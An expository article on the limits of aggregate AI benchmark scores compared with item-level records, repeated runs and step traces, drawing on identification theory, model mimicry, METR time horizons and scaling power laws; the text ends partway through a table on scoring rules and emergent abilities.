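# What aggregate scores and item-level records can show about how an AI system works

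## What aggregate scores, item records and mechanisms are

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to test AI systems. Developers usually publish the outcome as one number, such as the percentage of correct answers, which measures how well the system did. People often also want to know how the system produced its results, because that affects what it will do with a question nobody has tried yet.

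Imagine two systems that take an arithmetic test several times. Each test has 100 multiplication problems drawn at random, with repeats allowed, from a large pool. One system, the recaller, has stored the answers to 60% of the pool and writes nonsense for the rest. The other, the calculator, has stored no answers. It works through each problem in five steps and gets each step right with probability 0.903, so it gets the whole problem right with probability 0.903 to the fifth power, or about 0.60. Both systems score about 60. Their scores also vary in the same way from test to test, with some at 55 and some at 64, because each system has a 60% chance of getting any randomly drawn problem right.

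The tester could tell the two apart by setting the same 100 problems a second time, but not by running more tests with newly drawn problems. The recaller would get the same 60 right and the same 40 wrong. The calculator doesn't always slip on the same problems, so it would get about 36 right both times (0.6 × 0.6), about 48 right only once and about 16 wrong both times. The calculator's working would also distinguish it from the recaller, if the tester had kept that working.

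An account of a mechanism is a claim about the process by which a system produces its answers, such as "the system looks up stored answers" or "the system calculates and sometimes slips". "The system gets 60% of these problems right" is a claim about performance, and it can be accurate even if everyone who reads it has the wrong account in mind. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes a vision system that was excellent at sorting images into categories such as "ship" and "horse", and that turned out to rely on the background of the picture, or on watermarks naming the image's source. Its test accuracy was real, but the natural account, that the system had learned what a horse looks like, was false, and the watermarks would not help it outside the test.

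### Five kinds of data

An item is a single test question or task. Test data differ in how much detail they include about each item.

| Kind of data | What it holds | In the arithmetic test |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate score | One number that summarises many results | 60 out of 100 |
| Score series | Aggregate scores of successive systems, with dates | 41, then 52, then 60 |
| Item-level record | The result on each item, with the item's content, the full response and the test conditions | 47 × 86, answer 4,032, wrong, no tools allowed |
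| Repeated runs | Results of separate attempts at the same item under the same conditions | 47 × 86: right, wrong, right |
| Step record | What the system did between question and answer | The five lines of working |

Two quantities can be calculated directly from the richer kinds of record. The two-run success rate is the probability that two separate runs of the same task both succeed. It is 0.60 for the recaller and 0.36 for the calculator. The hazard is the rate of failure at a particular point in a task, given that the system has not failed earlier. For the calculator, it is 0.097 at every step. Estimating the hazard directly requires a step record.

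An aggregate score depends on the choice of items as well as on the system. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The same program would score much higher if it were tested only on light-skinned faces.

Burnell and 15 co-authors called for better reporting of AI evaluations in an article in *Science*. They cited an analysis that found only 4% of papers at top AI venues fully reported their evaluation results. They asked researchers to break scores down by features that might matter, and to release the test items, their labels, and every recorded result for every system on every item, including response times and traces where these exist. Outsiders could in principle rerun the tests, but this gets more expensive as systems and benchmarks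 grow.

In *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built an archive, OpenEval, to show that such releases are practical. It holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. It stores the original item separately from the text the model received, and it attaches the model's configuration to each response so that readers can see the conditions that produced it. Coverage is uneven, ranging from 11 to 252 models per dataset. One objection is that published items end up in training data, which would lead models to recall the answers to those items instead of working them out. Jiang and colleagues reply that releases can be delayed, restricted to verified users or limited to some of the items. They add that a public list of items helps developers filter them from training data, though this works only if developers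 do the filtering.

Much of what researchers call item-level data contains less than the full record of each run. METR, a research non-profit, tests AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps with software tools. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff launch six independent runs per task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's public results with a dataset in which each row gives the AI, the task, the run number, whether the run succeeded, and the time a skilled human needs. This is enough to study repeated runs, but finding out where in a run the agent went wrong requires reading transcripts. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) did this for 63 failed runs in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, and sorted them by causes such as bad planning, giving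 up early or repeating an action that had already failed.

### When more data would not help

Economists faced this problem long before AI benchmarks existed. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, split inference into two steps. The researcher first infers the probability distribution that the observations come from, and then infers the structure that produced that distribution. More observations help with the first step. To isolate the second, Koopmans supposed that the researcher already knew the distribution exactly, and asked what would still be uncertain about the structure.

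Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in *identification*, their entry in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, give the definitions that follow from this. Two accounts are observationally equivalent, for a given kind of data, if they predict exactly the same distribution of those data. A feature of an account is identified if all observationally equivalent accounts agree on it, so that unlimited data would fix it uniquely. Their example is a quantity whose average equals μ₁ − μ₂. Enough measurements will show that the average is, say, −4, and so they identify the difference. They do not identify μ₁ or μ₂, since 1 and 5 fit as well as 10 and 14. An outside assumption can rescue the situation: if μ₂ is known to be three times μ₁, the two numbers must be 2 and 6. (Lewbel (2019), in *The Identification Zoo*, counts over two dozen terms for varieties of identification. The plain one is enough for benchmarks.)

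The arithmetic test has the same structure. Imagine a mixed system that has stored a share k of the pool and calculates the rest, with probability c of getting a calculated problem right. Its expected score is

s = k + (1 − k)c.

A score of 0.60 fits k = 0.6 with c = 0, which is the recaller, and k = 0 with c = 0.6, which is the calculator. It also fits k = 0.2 with c = 0.5, and endlessly many other mixtures. The aggregate score identifies s and leaves k wide open. Now add the two-run success rate,

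d = k + (1 − k)c².

Subtracting one equation from the other and rearranging gives c = (s − d)/(1 − s), from which k follows. If d is 0.40, then c is 0.5 and k is 0.2, and no other mixture fits both equations.

This solution assumes that stored answers are always right and that slips occur independently in each run, with the same probability on every calculated problem. Suppose instead that the calculator never slips at random but has learned a few wrong times-table entries, which make it fail on 40% of the pool. It then fails on the same problems every time, so its marks are identical to the recaller's however many runs there are, and the formula would wrongly give 60% as the share of answers it had stored. The wrong answers might still separate the two accounts, because a system that has learned 7 × 8 as 54 makes errors of a recognisable size. This is a good reason to keep the full response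 in an item-level record and not just a tick or a cross.

A shortage of data is a different problem from a lack of identification, though people often confuse the two. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, distinguishes them by their remedies. Statistical problems shrink as observations of the same kind accumulate, but identification problems can be solved only with stronger assumptions or a different kind of data. Suppose the tester sets just five problems twice. The recaller should get about three right both times, but the calculator will also get three or more right both times about one time in four, by luck. A hundred problems would be enough to tell them apart, since the expected counts are then 60 and 36. But if the tester records only the total score from each fresh sitting, more sittings will not help.

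METR's measurements have both problems. METR warns on its web page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current set of tasks. Of the 228 tasks in that set, 31 take a human eight hours or more (METR, 2026). More long tasks would make these measurements more reliable, though they are expensive to build. But the model behind the scale on which statisticians measure a task's difficulty shows that extra tasks would not fix the problem with that scale.

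### From item results to a time horizon

The logistic curve converts any number x, positive or negative, into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The probability is 0.12 at x = −2, 0.50 at x = 0, 0.73 at x = 1 and 0.88 at x = 2. The curve is S-shaped and steepest at x = 0. Equivalently, x is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p).

Item response models, which come from educational testing, put a comparison between the test-taker and the item in the place of x. In the two-parameter version

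x = slope × (ability − difficulty).

Each system has an ability, and each item has a difficulty and a slope. A system whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success, whatever the slope. A system one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time if the slope is 1 and 88% if the slope is 2, so items with steeper slopes separate strong systems from weak ones more sharply. A statistician estimates all these numbers together from a grid showing which items each system got right, because total scores alone don't contain enough information.

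The scale of such a model is not identified, meaning that the data don't determine its zero point or its unit. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, because the differences stay the same. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves them unchanged. An ability of 3 therefore has no meaning until a zero point and a unit are chosen. Nguyen and Fithian, who fit a related model to METR's data, have to fix the scale by convention.

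METR gets around this by measuring difficulty as the time a task takes humans. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (for two successes of 30 and 120 minutes, that is 60 minutes). Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks lacked valid times, so an expert's estimate is used instead. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out failed attempts probably makes the longest tasks look shorter than they are, since often fewer than half of the human attempts at these tasks succeed.

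The agent then attempts each task several times, and each run counts as a success or a failure. Where a task has a graded score, a threshold set by human performance draws the line. The probability of success on a task of human time t follows the logistic curve with

x = β × (log h − log t).

Logistic regression finds the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks. Compared with the item response model, this model uses log t in place of the learned difficulty and log h in place of the ability, and it has a slope β for each agent instead of each item. METR can also fit each agent without using other agents' results.

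The resulting curve, the probability that an agent completes a task plotted against human time, is its success curve. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses a chosen level, usually 50%. Since x is zero when t equals h, the fitted h is the 50% horizon. Take an agent with a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.6, using logarithms to base 2 so that each doubling of human time lowers x by 0.6:

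| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |

The same curve crosses 80% at about 12 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. That is typical of the agents in the original paper, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

Time horizons are easy to read, but they rest on the assumption that every doubling of the time a task takes a human adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated the shape of this relationship from the data, difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes and rose roughly in a straight line elsewhere. They estimate that extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

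A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks that take people two hours. METR reports that an agent built on GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time hardly distinguishes these tasks, so the different results come mostly from hidden difficulty, meaning differences in difficulty between items that the recorded features do not capture. The fit would have returned the same horizon if the agent had instead passed each of those tasks in half its runs, with the same overall success rate at every human time.

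## Why a total distinguishes no more than the records behind it

A score of 60 out of 100 is a count of the correct answers among 100 marked ones. The count leaves out which answers were correct and adds no new information. So if two accounts of the system make the same predictions about the marked answers, they also make the same predictions about the count, and no number of such scores can distinguish between them.

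The argument has two premises:

1. A fixed rule turns the item records into the total, and the rule is the same whichever account is true.
2. An account that gives a probability to every possible set of item records also gives one to every total. The probability of a total of 60 is the sum of the probabilities of all the sets of records with exactly 60 correct answers.

Accounts that are observationally equivalent for the records are also equivalent for the total, because the total is the sum of the records. The converse fails, because many different sets of records have the same total. On a 100-item test, about 10²⁸ patterns of right and wrong answers add up to 60. Suppose that, on a two-question test, one account predicts that the system always gets question 1 right and question 2 wrong, and a rival predicts the reverse. Both predict a total of 1 every time, so we need the records to tell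 them apart.

The first premise can fail in practice, because the records a developer releases may not be the ones that produced the total. If graders gave partial credit but the published file marks each item only as right or wrong, the total was computed from more detailed scores and may contain information that the file lacks. The argument applies only to the records used to compute the total.

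### How much a total loses

Observational equivalence is all or nothing, but accounts can also be nearly equivalent. Relative entropy measures how far apart two accounts are. Suppose account B is true, and write P_B(x) and P_A(x) for the probabilities that accounts B and A give to an outcome x. Then

D(B‖A) = Σ P_B(x) × ln [P_B(x) / P_A(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. The logarithm is the weight of evidence that outcome x provides for B over A, and D is the average weight when B is true. Its unit is the nat. For someone who starts undecided, with odds of 1 to 1, the logarithm of the odds in favour of B grows by D on average with each independent observation. Odds of 100 to 1 have a logarithm of 4.6, so two accounts that are 0.46 nats apart need about ten observations to get there. D is zero only if the accounts are observationally equivalent.

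The data-processing inequality concerns any quantity T that a fixed rule computes from the records R:

D_T(B‖A) ≤ D_R(B‖A).

In words, no summary of the records makes two accounts easier to tell apart than the records themselves. To see why, imagine learning the total first and the rest of the records afterwards. The evidence from the two stages adds up:

D(records) = D(total) + average D(records, given the total).

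Relative entropy is never negative, so the last term is zero or more. This term is exactly the evidence lost by keeping only the total, which is the evidence that knowing which items were right adds to knowing how many were right.

Sometimes the total is as useful as the item records for choosing between two accounts of a system. Suppose one account gives the system a 60% chance of answering each item correctly, and another gives it a 70% chance. Once the total is known to be 63, every pattern with 63 correct answers is equally likely under both accounts, so the pattern can't favour either of them. Statisticians call the total *sufficient* here.

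### Two accounts with the same average

The next example is invented, and its figures are calculated from made-up success rates. A tester draws items at random from a large pool. Half of the pool is familiar to the system, meaning that its training included very similar items. Familiarity makes no difference according to account A and a big difference according to account B.

| | Familiar item | Unfamiliar item | Item drawn at random |
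|---|---|---|---|
| Account A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Account B | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

Under both accounts, the system has a 0.60 chance of getting each randomly drawn item right, independently of the others. The total therefore has the same distribution under both accounts, and D for the total is zero.

Now suppose that each record includes a label, "familiar" or "unfamiliar". If B is true, the average evidence for B from a familiar item is

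0.95 × ln(0.95/0.60) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.40) ≈ 0.33 nats,

and from an unfamiliar item it is

0.25 × ln(0.25/0.60) + 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.40) ≈ 0.25 nats.

Each item thus provides about 0.29 nats on average, so about 16 items bring the expected log-odds to 4.6, or odds of 100 to 1. Luck still matters a good deal with so few items, and a result one standard deviation below the average gives odds of only about 10 to 1. If A is true instead, about 11 items give the same expected odds in A's favour.

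Without the labels, the records can't distinguish the two accounts. Under both, each entry is a tick with probability 0.60 regardless of the rest, so the ordered list of ticks and crosses has the same distribution. Even a million unlabelled results are as useless for this question as their total. The data-processing inequality means that a total can't distinguish the accounts better than the records behind it, but it doesn't guarantee that the records will do any better.

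Running each item twice brings some of the evidence back, even without labels. If the two runs are independent once the item is fixed, the accounts predict:

| | Both runs succeed | One run succeeds | Neither succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account A | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Account B | 0.4825 | 0.235 | 0.2825 |

If B is true, an item that went well once is probably familiar and will probably go well again. Running an item twice then gives about 0.13 nats of evidence, so expected odds of 100 to 1 take about 34 items, or 68 runs, compared with 16 runs for labelled items.

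### What has to be added to item records

Item records can distinguish accounts like these only when combined with something else, which could be features of the items, repeated runs, other systems' results, or items designed to tell the accounts apart.

**Item features** help the tester most in the example, even when some labels are wrong. If one item in five is mislabelled, Account B predicts 0.81 on items labelled familiar and 0.39 on items labelled unfamiliar, and the tester needs about 48 items instead of 16. Thinking of the right feature is harder. Burnell and colleagues describe a spatial reasoning benchmark whose makers varied its concepts systematically. Systems did much worse on problems about boundaries than on problems about "top" or "bottom". Nobody could have found this out from a file that listed only item numbers and marks. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that annotating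 every item takes a lot of labour.

**Repeated runs** don't require anyone to guess the feature in advance, but they reveal less. In the example, they show that some items are easier for the system than others. They don't show that familiarity is the reason, because any other hidden difference of the same size would produce the same table. Runs of AI agents vary even on the same task, which raises further questions.

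When items are not labeled as familiar or unfamiliar, another system's results can substitute for the labels. Suppose a second system is known to succeed on 95% of the familiar items and 25% of the unfamiliar ones. Its result on an item then roughly indicates whether the item is familiar. The table of joint results for the two systems is the same as the table for two runs, so about 34 items are again enough.

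With real data, testers rarely have a second system they understand so well, but patterns across many systems can still be informative. In *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, Jiang and colleagues studied Task 15 of the bAbI benchmark, a set of short puzzles meant to test basic deduction. In a typical puzzle, wolves are afraid of mice, Emily is a wolf, and the question is what Emily is afraid of. They sorted the puzzles into three clusters using a form of factor analysis, which looks for groups of items on which the same models tend to succeed or fail. The clusters matched the correct answers almost perfectly. All 240 puzzles with the answer "sheep" fell into one cluster, 326 of the 332 "wolf" puzzles into another, and nearly all the "mouse" and "cat" puzzles into the third.

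Deduction should be no harder when the answer is a sheep than when it is a wolf. Jiang and colleagues infer that the scores partly reflect which animals a model tends to pick, perhaps because it has learned that wolves are frightening. This inference is about the models as a group, and some of them may reason properly. Readers could not have seen the pattern from each model's percentage correct, or from one model's full records without the answers attached.

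Comparisons across systems can also expose bad items. Using the results of 66 models on 567 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, Jiang and colleagues compared success on each question with the score on all the others. The correlation was 0.84 for one question but close to zero or negative for some others, on which some models that did well on the rest of the benchmark did worse. A wrong answer to such a question is weak evidence about how a system works, because the question or its answer key may be faulty.

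With **designed items**, the tester changes the test itself by writing new problems unlike anything in the training data. Account A predicts a score of 60% on these problems, and account B predicts 25%. If B is true, about 18 of them give expected odds of 100 to 1 in its favor. The total is sufficient here because all the items are alike under both accounts, so the tester can go back to reporting a single number.

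### When totals are enough

Totals can rule out many accounts of how a system works. If a system scores 25% on a fair sample of new problems, we don't need item-level records to conclude that it doesn't have a 60% chance on each of them. With enough answers, totals will also separate accounts whose predicted totals differ only slightly. An account that gives the system a 60% chance on every item and one that gives it a 70% chance are only about 0.02 nats apart per answer, but roughly 200 answers give expected odds of 100 to 1 between them.

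Most accounts of a mechanism don't predict a particular total. For example, the claim that a system recalls stored answers predicts a score of 60% only if we add that it has stored 60% of the answers. If the score turns out to be 75%, a defender can keep the account by raising the assumed share to 75%. A total can refute an account only if the account's adjustable quantities were set independently of that total.

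Separate totals for each condition can distinguish much more than a single total can. Suppose a developer reports scores of 47 out of 50 on familiar items and 13 out of 50 on unfamiliar ones. For deciding between accounts A and B, these two scores contain all the evidence in the 100 labelled records. Each condition serves the same purpose as an item with a known feature. A success curve uses the same idea, with the time humans take on a task as the condition.

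Experiments on forgetting show how much the number of conditions matters. People learn a list of words, and the experimenter records the proportion they remember after various delays. In *Assessing the distinguishability of models and the informativeness of data*, Navarro, Pitt and Myung (2004) generated artificial results from one mathematical model of forgetting, then fitted both that model and a rival to them. With a sample size of 40, the true model fitted better by an average of only 0.7 nats when there were five delays, but by 8.6 nats when there were 13. Every data point was an aggregate, but the models predicted differently shaped curves across the delays.

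Totals that mix the conditions can still provide a little evidence if the tester controls the mixture. Suppose every test has exactly 50 familiar and 50 unfamiliar items. Both accounts still predict an average of 60, but the scores now vary less under B, with a standard deviation of about 3.4 instead of 4.9. The tester would need about 45 complete tests, or 4,500 answers, to reach expected odds of 100 to 1 from this difference in spread, whereas 16 labelled answers would be enough.

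### Patterns found after the fact

A more worrying objection is that detailed records make it easy to find meaningless patterns. An analyst who has only a total can test very little, but one who has 100 items with 20 features each will probably find some pattern. If none of the 20 features matters, and each is tested separately at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is about 64%.

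Burnell and colleagues recommend detailed breakdowns, but to reduce this risk they advise researchers to choose the important features before looking at the results where possible, correct for the number of comparisons, and use a large and varied set of items. The risk is fairly low for the bAbI clusters, because only nine puzzles fell outside the pattern. A feature that separated 12 successes from 8 failures in one model would deserve much less trust.

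These precautions don't solve a related problem with flexible accounts. If the success rates in the familiarity example are unknown and the analyst estimates them from the labelled data, the account with two rates will always fit at least as well as the account with one, because its two rates can be set equal. This is true even of data from a system that treats all the items alike. A better fit therefore doesn't establish that the account with two rates is right, or even that the data could have distinguished it from its rival.

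### Model mimicry

Mathematical psychologists call this problem model mimicry: one model produces, or closely fits, the data that another model would generate. Wagenmakers, Ratcliff and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing model mimicry using the parametric bootstrap*, proposed measuring it by simulation. Schultheis and Naidu (2014), in *Multi-Model Comparison Using the Cross-Fitting Method*, set out the procedure for two models, A and B:

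1. Choose values for A's adjustable quantities.
2. Use A with these values to generate an artificial dataset like the real one.
3. Fit both models to the artificial data and note how much better one fits than the other.
4. Do this many times, then repeat the whole procedure with B generating the data.

This produces two distributions of differences in fit, one assuming A is true and one assuming B is true. The analyst then checks under which distribution the difference observed in the real data is more likely. If the distributions overlap almost completely, the experiment can't distinguish the models, and the analyst can find this out before collecting any data.

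In the familiarity example, standard statistical theory gives the answer without a simulation. If the system really has one success rate, the two-rate account will still fit a large labelled test better by about 0.5 nats on average, and by more than 1.9 nats in about one test in 20. If the true rates are 0.95 and 0.25, the two-rate account's advantage on 100 labelled items will be about 29 nats. An advantage of 0.5 is therefore what mimicry alone would produce, while 29 is strong evidence for two rates. If the items were unlabelled and each run once, the two accounts would fit every dataset equally well, however large it was.

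The choice of values in step 1 matters a lot. Wagenmakers and colleagues described estimating them from random resamples of the real data, or drawing them from a broad range fixed without looking at the data. Schultheis and Naidu compared both options on artificial data from three models of forgetting, in 54 combinations of noise, amount of data and other settings. Using values estimated from the data rarely identified the true model more often than picking the best fit did, and frequently identified it less often. Only the values chosen without the data corrected properly for flexibility. The test covered three closely related formulas, so the result may not hold for other models.

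Navarro and colleagues use similar simulations in a method they call landscaping. They plot one model's fit to each artificial dataset against the other model's fit, then add the real data to the plot. They applied this to four models of forgetting and 77 real datasets from 16 studies. On ordinary measures of fit, one model was clearly worse than the rest, but the other three were too close to rank.

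The simulations helped to explain the deadlock. For any pair of models, at least 70% of the datasets were typical of what both would produce. Only 13 datasets, or 17%, clearly suited one model of a pair and not the other. Another ten were unlike anything any of the four models would produce. Three of these came from a careful study whose curves were too smooth and too similar for noise to be the explanation. An analyst who only ranked the models would still have picked a best model for these datasets.

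One model may imitate another better than the other can imitate it. In one typical experiment, a sum of several exponential curves could imitate a simpler hyperbolic curve quite well. The hyperbolic model fitted better by only 4.5 nats on average when it was true, while the sum of exponentials fitted better by 23.5 when it was true. Evidence for the more flexible model is easier to obtain in this design, so failing to find it is some evidence against that model.

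Larger samples generally made the models easier to separate in the simulations. Navarro and colleagues compared two designs with six delays each. When the sum of exponentials was the true model, its advantage over the hyperbolic curve rose from 3.9 nats with a sample size of 280 to 94 nats with 1,728. Across the real datasets, however, sample size had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly the data favoured one model over another. A large sample makes decisive results possible, but people also have to behave in a way that one model fits better than another.

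Changing a test's design can help more than enlarging the sample. Navarro and colleagues compared two models of how people combine what they see and hear to identify a spoken syllable. With 16 combinations of sight and sound, 30% of the artificial datasets generated by one model were fitted better by the other. Adding ten trials with only sight or only sound cut this to 1%, because the models made different predictions about those trials. Before adding a thousand items to a benchmark, a tester can likewise simulate rival accounts of how the system works to check whether any of those items would distinguish them.

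If the record holds only right and wrong answers, some accounts can't be told apart whichever items the tester chooses. Gutkin and Heck (2025), in *Extensions of multinomial processing tree models for continuous variables*, discuss two models of how people identify weapons that make different assumptions about the process but are statistically equivalent. They test extensions of such models that analyse people's choices together with a continuous measurement, such as response time. Adding a second measurement might make it possible to distinguish between the equivalent models.

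## How averaging changes the shape of a curve

Each point on a curve drawn across several conditions, such as a forgetting curve, is usually an average over many people or items. The average curve can have a shape that no individual person's or item's curve has.

Suppose ten people try to memorise a list that they see ten times. Each person recalls nothing until one repetition and everything from then on, and that repetition is different for each person. The group's average recall rises in a straight line, by 10 percentage points per repetition, although nobody learned gradually.

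The same construction works for any rising curve. Let F(n) be the average recall after n repetitions. The average of a large group follows F if a share F(n) − F(n − 1) of the group learns the whole list at each repetition n, but also if everybody's recall climbs gradually along F. We therefore can't tell from the average curve whether people learned suddenly or gradually.

According to *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, a paper on category learning, the psychologist William Estes pointed out in 1956 that infinitely many sets of individual curves could produce the same mean curve. He concluded that averaged data generally can't show the form of an individual's learning.

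The mistake is easy to make with real learners. *Rapid learning dynamics in individual honeybees during classical conditioning* reports that most of the bees that responded at all did so on the second trial, after a single pairing of the signal with the reward. The group's average suggested that bees needed at least three training trials to reach their final level of responding, because it combined how many bees ever responded, when they started and how reliably they kept going.

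For decades, memory researchers continued to infer gradual learning from average curves. In a design that Donald Hebb introduced in 1961, people recall many lists, one of which is repeated, and average recall of that list improves steadily. Musfeld and Oberauer (2026), in *Revisiting Hebb*, simulated gradual learners and one-step learners and got almost identical averages. They then estimated when each person in two experiments began learning and how fast they learned. About 300 people saw the same array of six coloured squares 30 times, and about 300 saw the same nine consonants 20 times. Many never improved on the repeated material. Those who did tended to start late and then improve faster than the average curve suggests. This is evidence against the idea that every repetition adds a little, though fast learning is not quite the same as learning in one step.

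### The law of practice

People get faster at almost any task with practice, by large amounts at first and smaller ones later. Psychologists have described this with two formulas for the time a response takes after N trials:

power law: time = A + B × N^(−r)

exponential law: time = A + B × e^(−rN)

A is the best time the person can reach, B sets how much practice can reduce the time, and r is the learning rate. Under the exponential law, each trial cuts the remaining excess over A by the same proportion. Under the power law, that proportion shrinks as r/N, where N is the number of trials, as if practice made the person less able to learn.

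*Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) describes how the evidence first favoured the power law and later the exponential law. In 1981, Newell and Rosenbloom averaged the data from each of 15 experiments across participants, and the power law fitted better every time. Several theories of skill took the power law as a fact to explain. Logan's instance theory, for example, derives it from a race between stored memories. In 2000, Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort fitted both formulas to each person and condition separately, in 17 data sets covering tasks such as visual search and mental arithmetic. The exponential law fitted better in most cases.

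The average can mislead, as in this invented example of two learners who start with the same excess time. The fast learner's excess halves every 10 trials and the slow learner's every 100. On the first trial, their average excess shrinks by 3.7%. After 100 trials, the fast learner has almost no excess left, so the average shrinks at the slow learner's rate, 0.7% per trial. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that learning slows down, even though neither learner's rate has changed.

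Averaging exponential curves gives another exponential curve if everyone has the same r and people differ only in A and B. If r differs, the average is no longer exponential, and people nearly always differ in how fast they learn. *Power laws of learning and forgetting* describes simulations by R. B. Anderson in which averages of many differently shaped curves, not only exponentials, tended to look like power laws. A power law in averaged data is therefore weak evidence for any mechanism that predicts one.

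The exponential formula may have fit the individual curves better in 2000 partly because it was more flexible, so that result alone didn't settle the question. Evans and colleagues, a team that included the 2000 paper's three authors, reanalysed the same 17 experiments and one more with a method that accounts for flexibility. They also allowed for learning that starts slowly. An exponential law with a slow start, which neither of the original formulas allows for, did best in a clear majority of the tasks.

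### Repeated attempts at the same problems

Language models produce the same kind of average when they make many attempts at a set of problems. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that the problem is still unsolved after k attempts is

(1 − p)^k,

which falls exponentially. To get the average over a benchmark, we have to say how p varies between problems. If it is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average share of unsolved problems is

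∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1).

| Attempts | Unsolved, if every problem has p = 0.5 | Unsolved, if p is spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.1% |

The two benchmarks look the same after one attempt, but the later part of the second curve depends almost entirely on very hard problems. After 100 attempts, most of the problems still unsolved have a p of around 1/100 or less, and about 1% of the benchmark's problems are that hard.

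More generally, suppose the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like C × p^(b − 1), where b is a positive number. With b = 1 the density is flat, as in the table. With b below 1, problems pile up near zero, and with b above 1 they thin out. For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−pk), so for large k the average share of unsolved problems is approximately

∫ e^(−pk) × C × p^(b − 1) dp.

Substituting u = pk turns this into

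C × k^(−b) × ∫ e^(−u) × u^(b − 1) du.

The remaining integral doesn't depend on k and equals the constant Γ(b). The average therefore falls like k^(−b), a power law. The easier problems don't affect the exponent, because their contribution shrinks exponentially as k grows. If b is 0.5, cutting the unsolved share to a tenth of its value takes 100 times as many attempts.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) used this argument in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* to explain a puzzling result from Brown and colleagues (2024). When models make many attempts at mathematics problems, the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power law in the number of attempts. (Once few problems remain unsolved, this quantity is nearly equal to the unsolved share.) The explanation drew on Brown and colleagues' records for Pythia, a family of open language models of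 different sizes, on 128 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH.

On each problem the curve fell exponentially, and the average over the 128 problems fell as a power law. The exponential fall was almost guaranteed, since every attempt was an independent draw from the same model. It was more informative that the success rates included enough very small values to produce the power law. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse of the derivation. If attempts are independent and the density of success rates meets some mild conditions, an average that falls like k^(−b) requires a density that behaves like p^(b − 1) near zero.

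Researchers can therefore predict the exponent without tracing the whole curve, by fitting a distribution to the single-attempt success rates and calculating the exponent from it. Another method fits a straight line to the average curve on logarithmic axes. The two methods gave closely matching exponents when the researchers used all the Pythia data. On artificial data with a known exponent, the distribution method's relative error was about a tenth of the straight-line method's. The straight-line method needed between 100 and 10,000 times as much computation to reach the same accuracy.

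This prediction depends on problems that nobody has seen the model solve. If a model makes 1,000 attempts at a problem with p = 0.00001, they will almost certainly all fail, so the results won't distinguish that problem from one the model can never solve. The distribution method counts the problems with no successes and relies on the fitted formula to spread them between zero and the smallest measurable rate. If 5% of the problems were impossible for the model, the average failure rate would level off at 5% instead of continuing along the power law.

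The per-problem records show that the exponent reflects how hard the problems in a set are for a particular model, not a process that makes attempts less productive. If a tester removed every problem with p below 0.01, the average would eventually fall exponentially, even though the model hadn't changed. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws appear partly because benchmark designers aim for a wide spread of difficulty, and partly because researchers are more likely to write about a striking pattern.

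The average curve alone would not rule out diminishing returns. Suppose all problems are equally hard and the chance of success falls with each failure, from 1/2 on the first attempt to 1/3 on the second and 1/4 on the third. The share still unsolved after k attempts is then 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on, or 1/(k + 1), the same as in the evenly spread benchmark. This experiment rules out that explanation because the model keeps no memory of earlier attempts. It remains possible for a person, or for an AI agent within a single long task, where a mixture of constant hazards can also look like a single falling hazard.

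### Scoring rules and sudden gains

Researchers disagree about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they get larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Their examples included tasks on which models below a certain size scored no better than chance and larger models scored much better.

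Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that the scoring rule creates many of these jumps. If a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability q, and the answer has L digits, the chance of a fully correct answer is about q^L. (The calculator in the arithmetic test, which needed five correct steps, follows the same formula.) For a ten-digit answer:

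| Chance of getting each digit right | Expected wrong digits | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2.8% |
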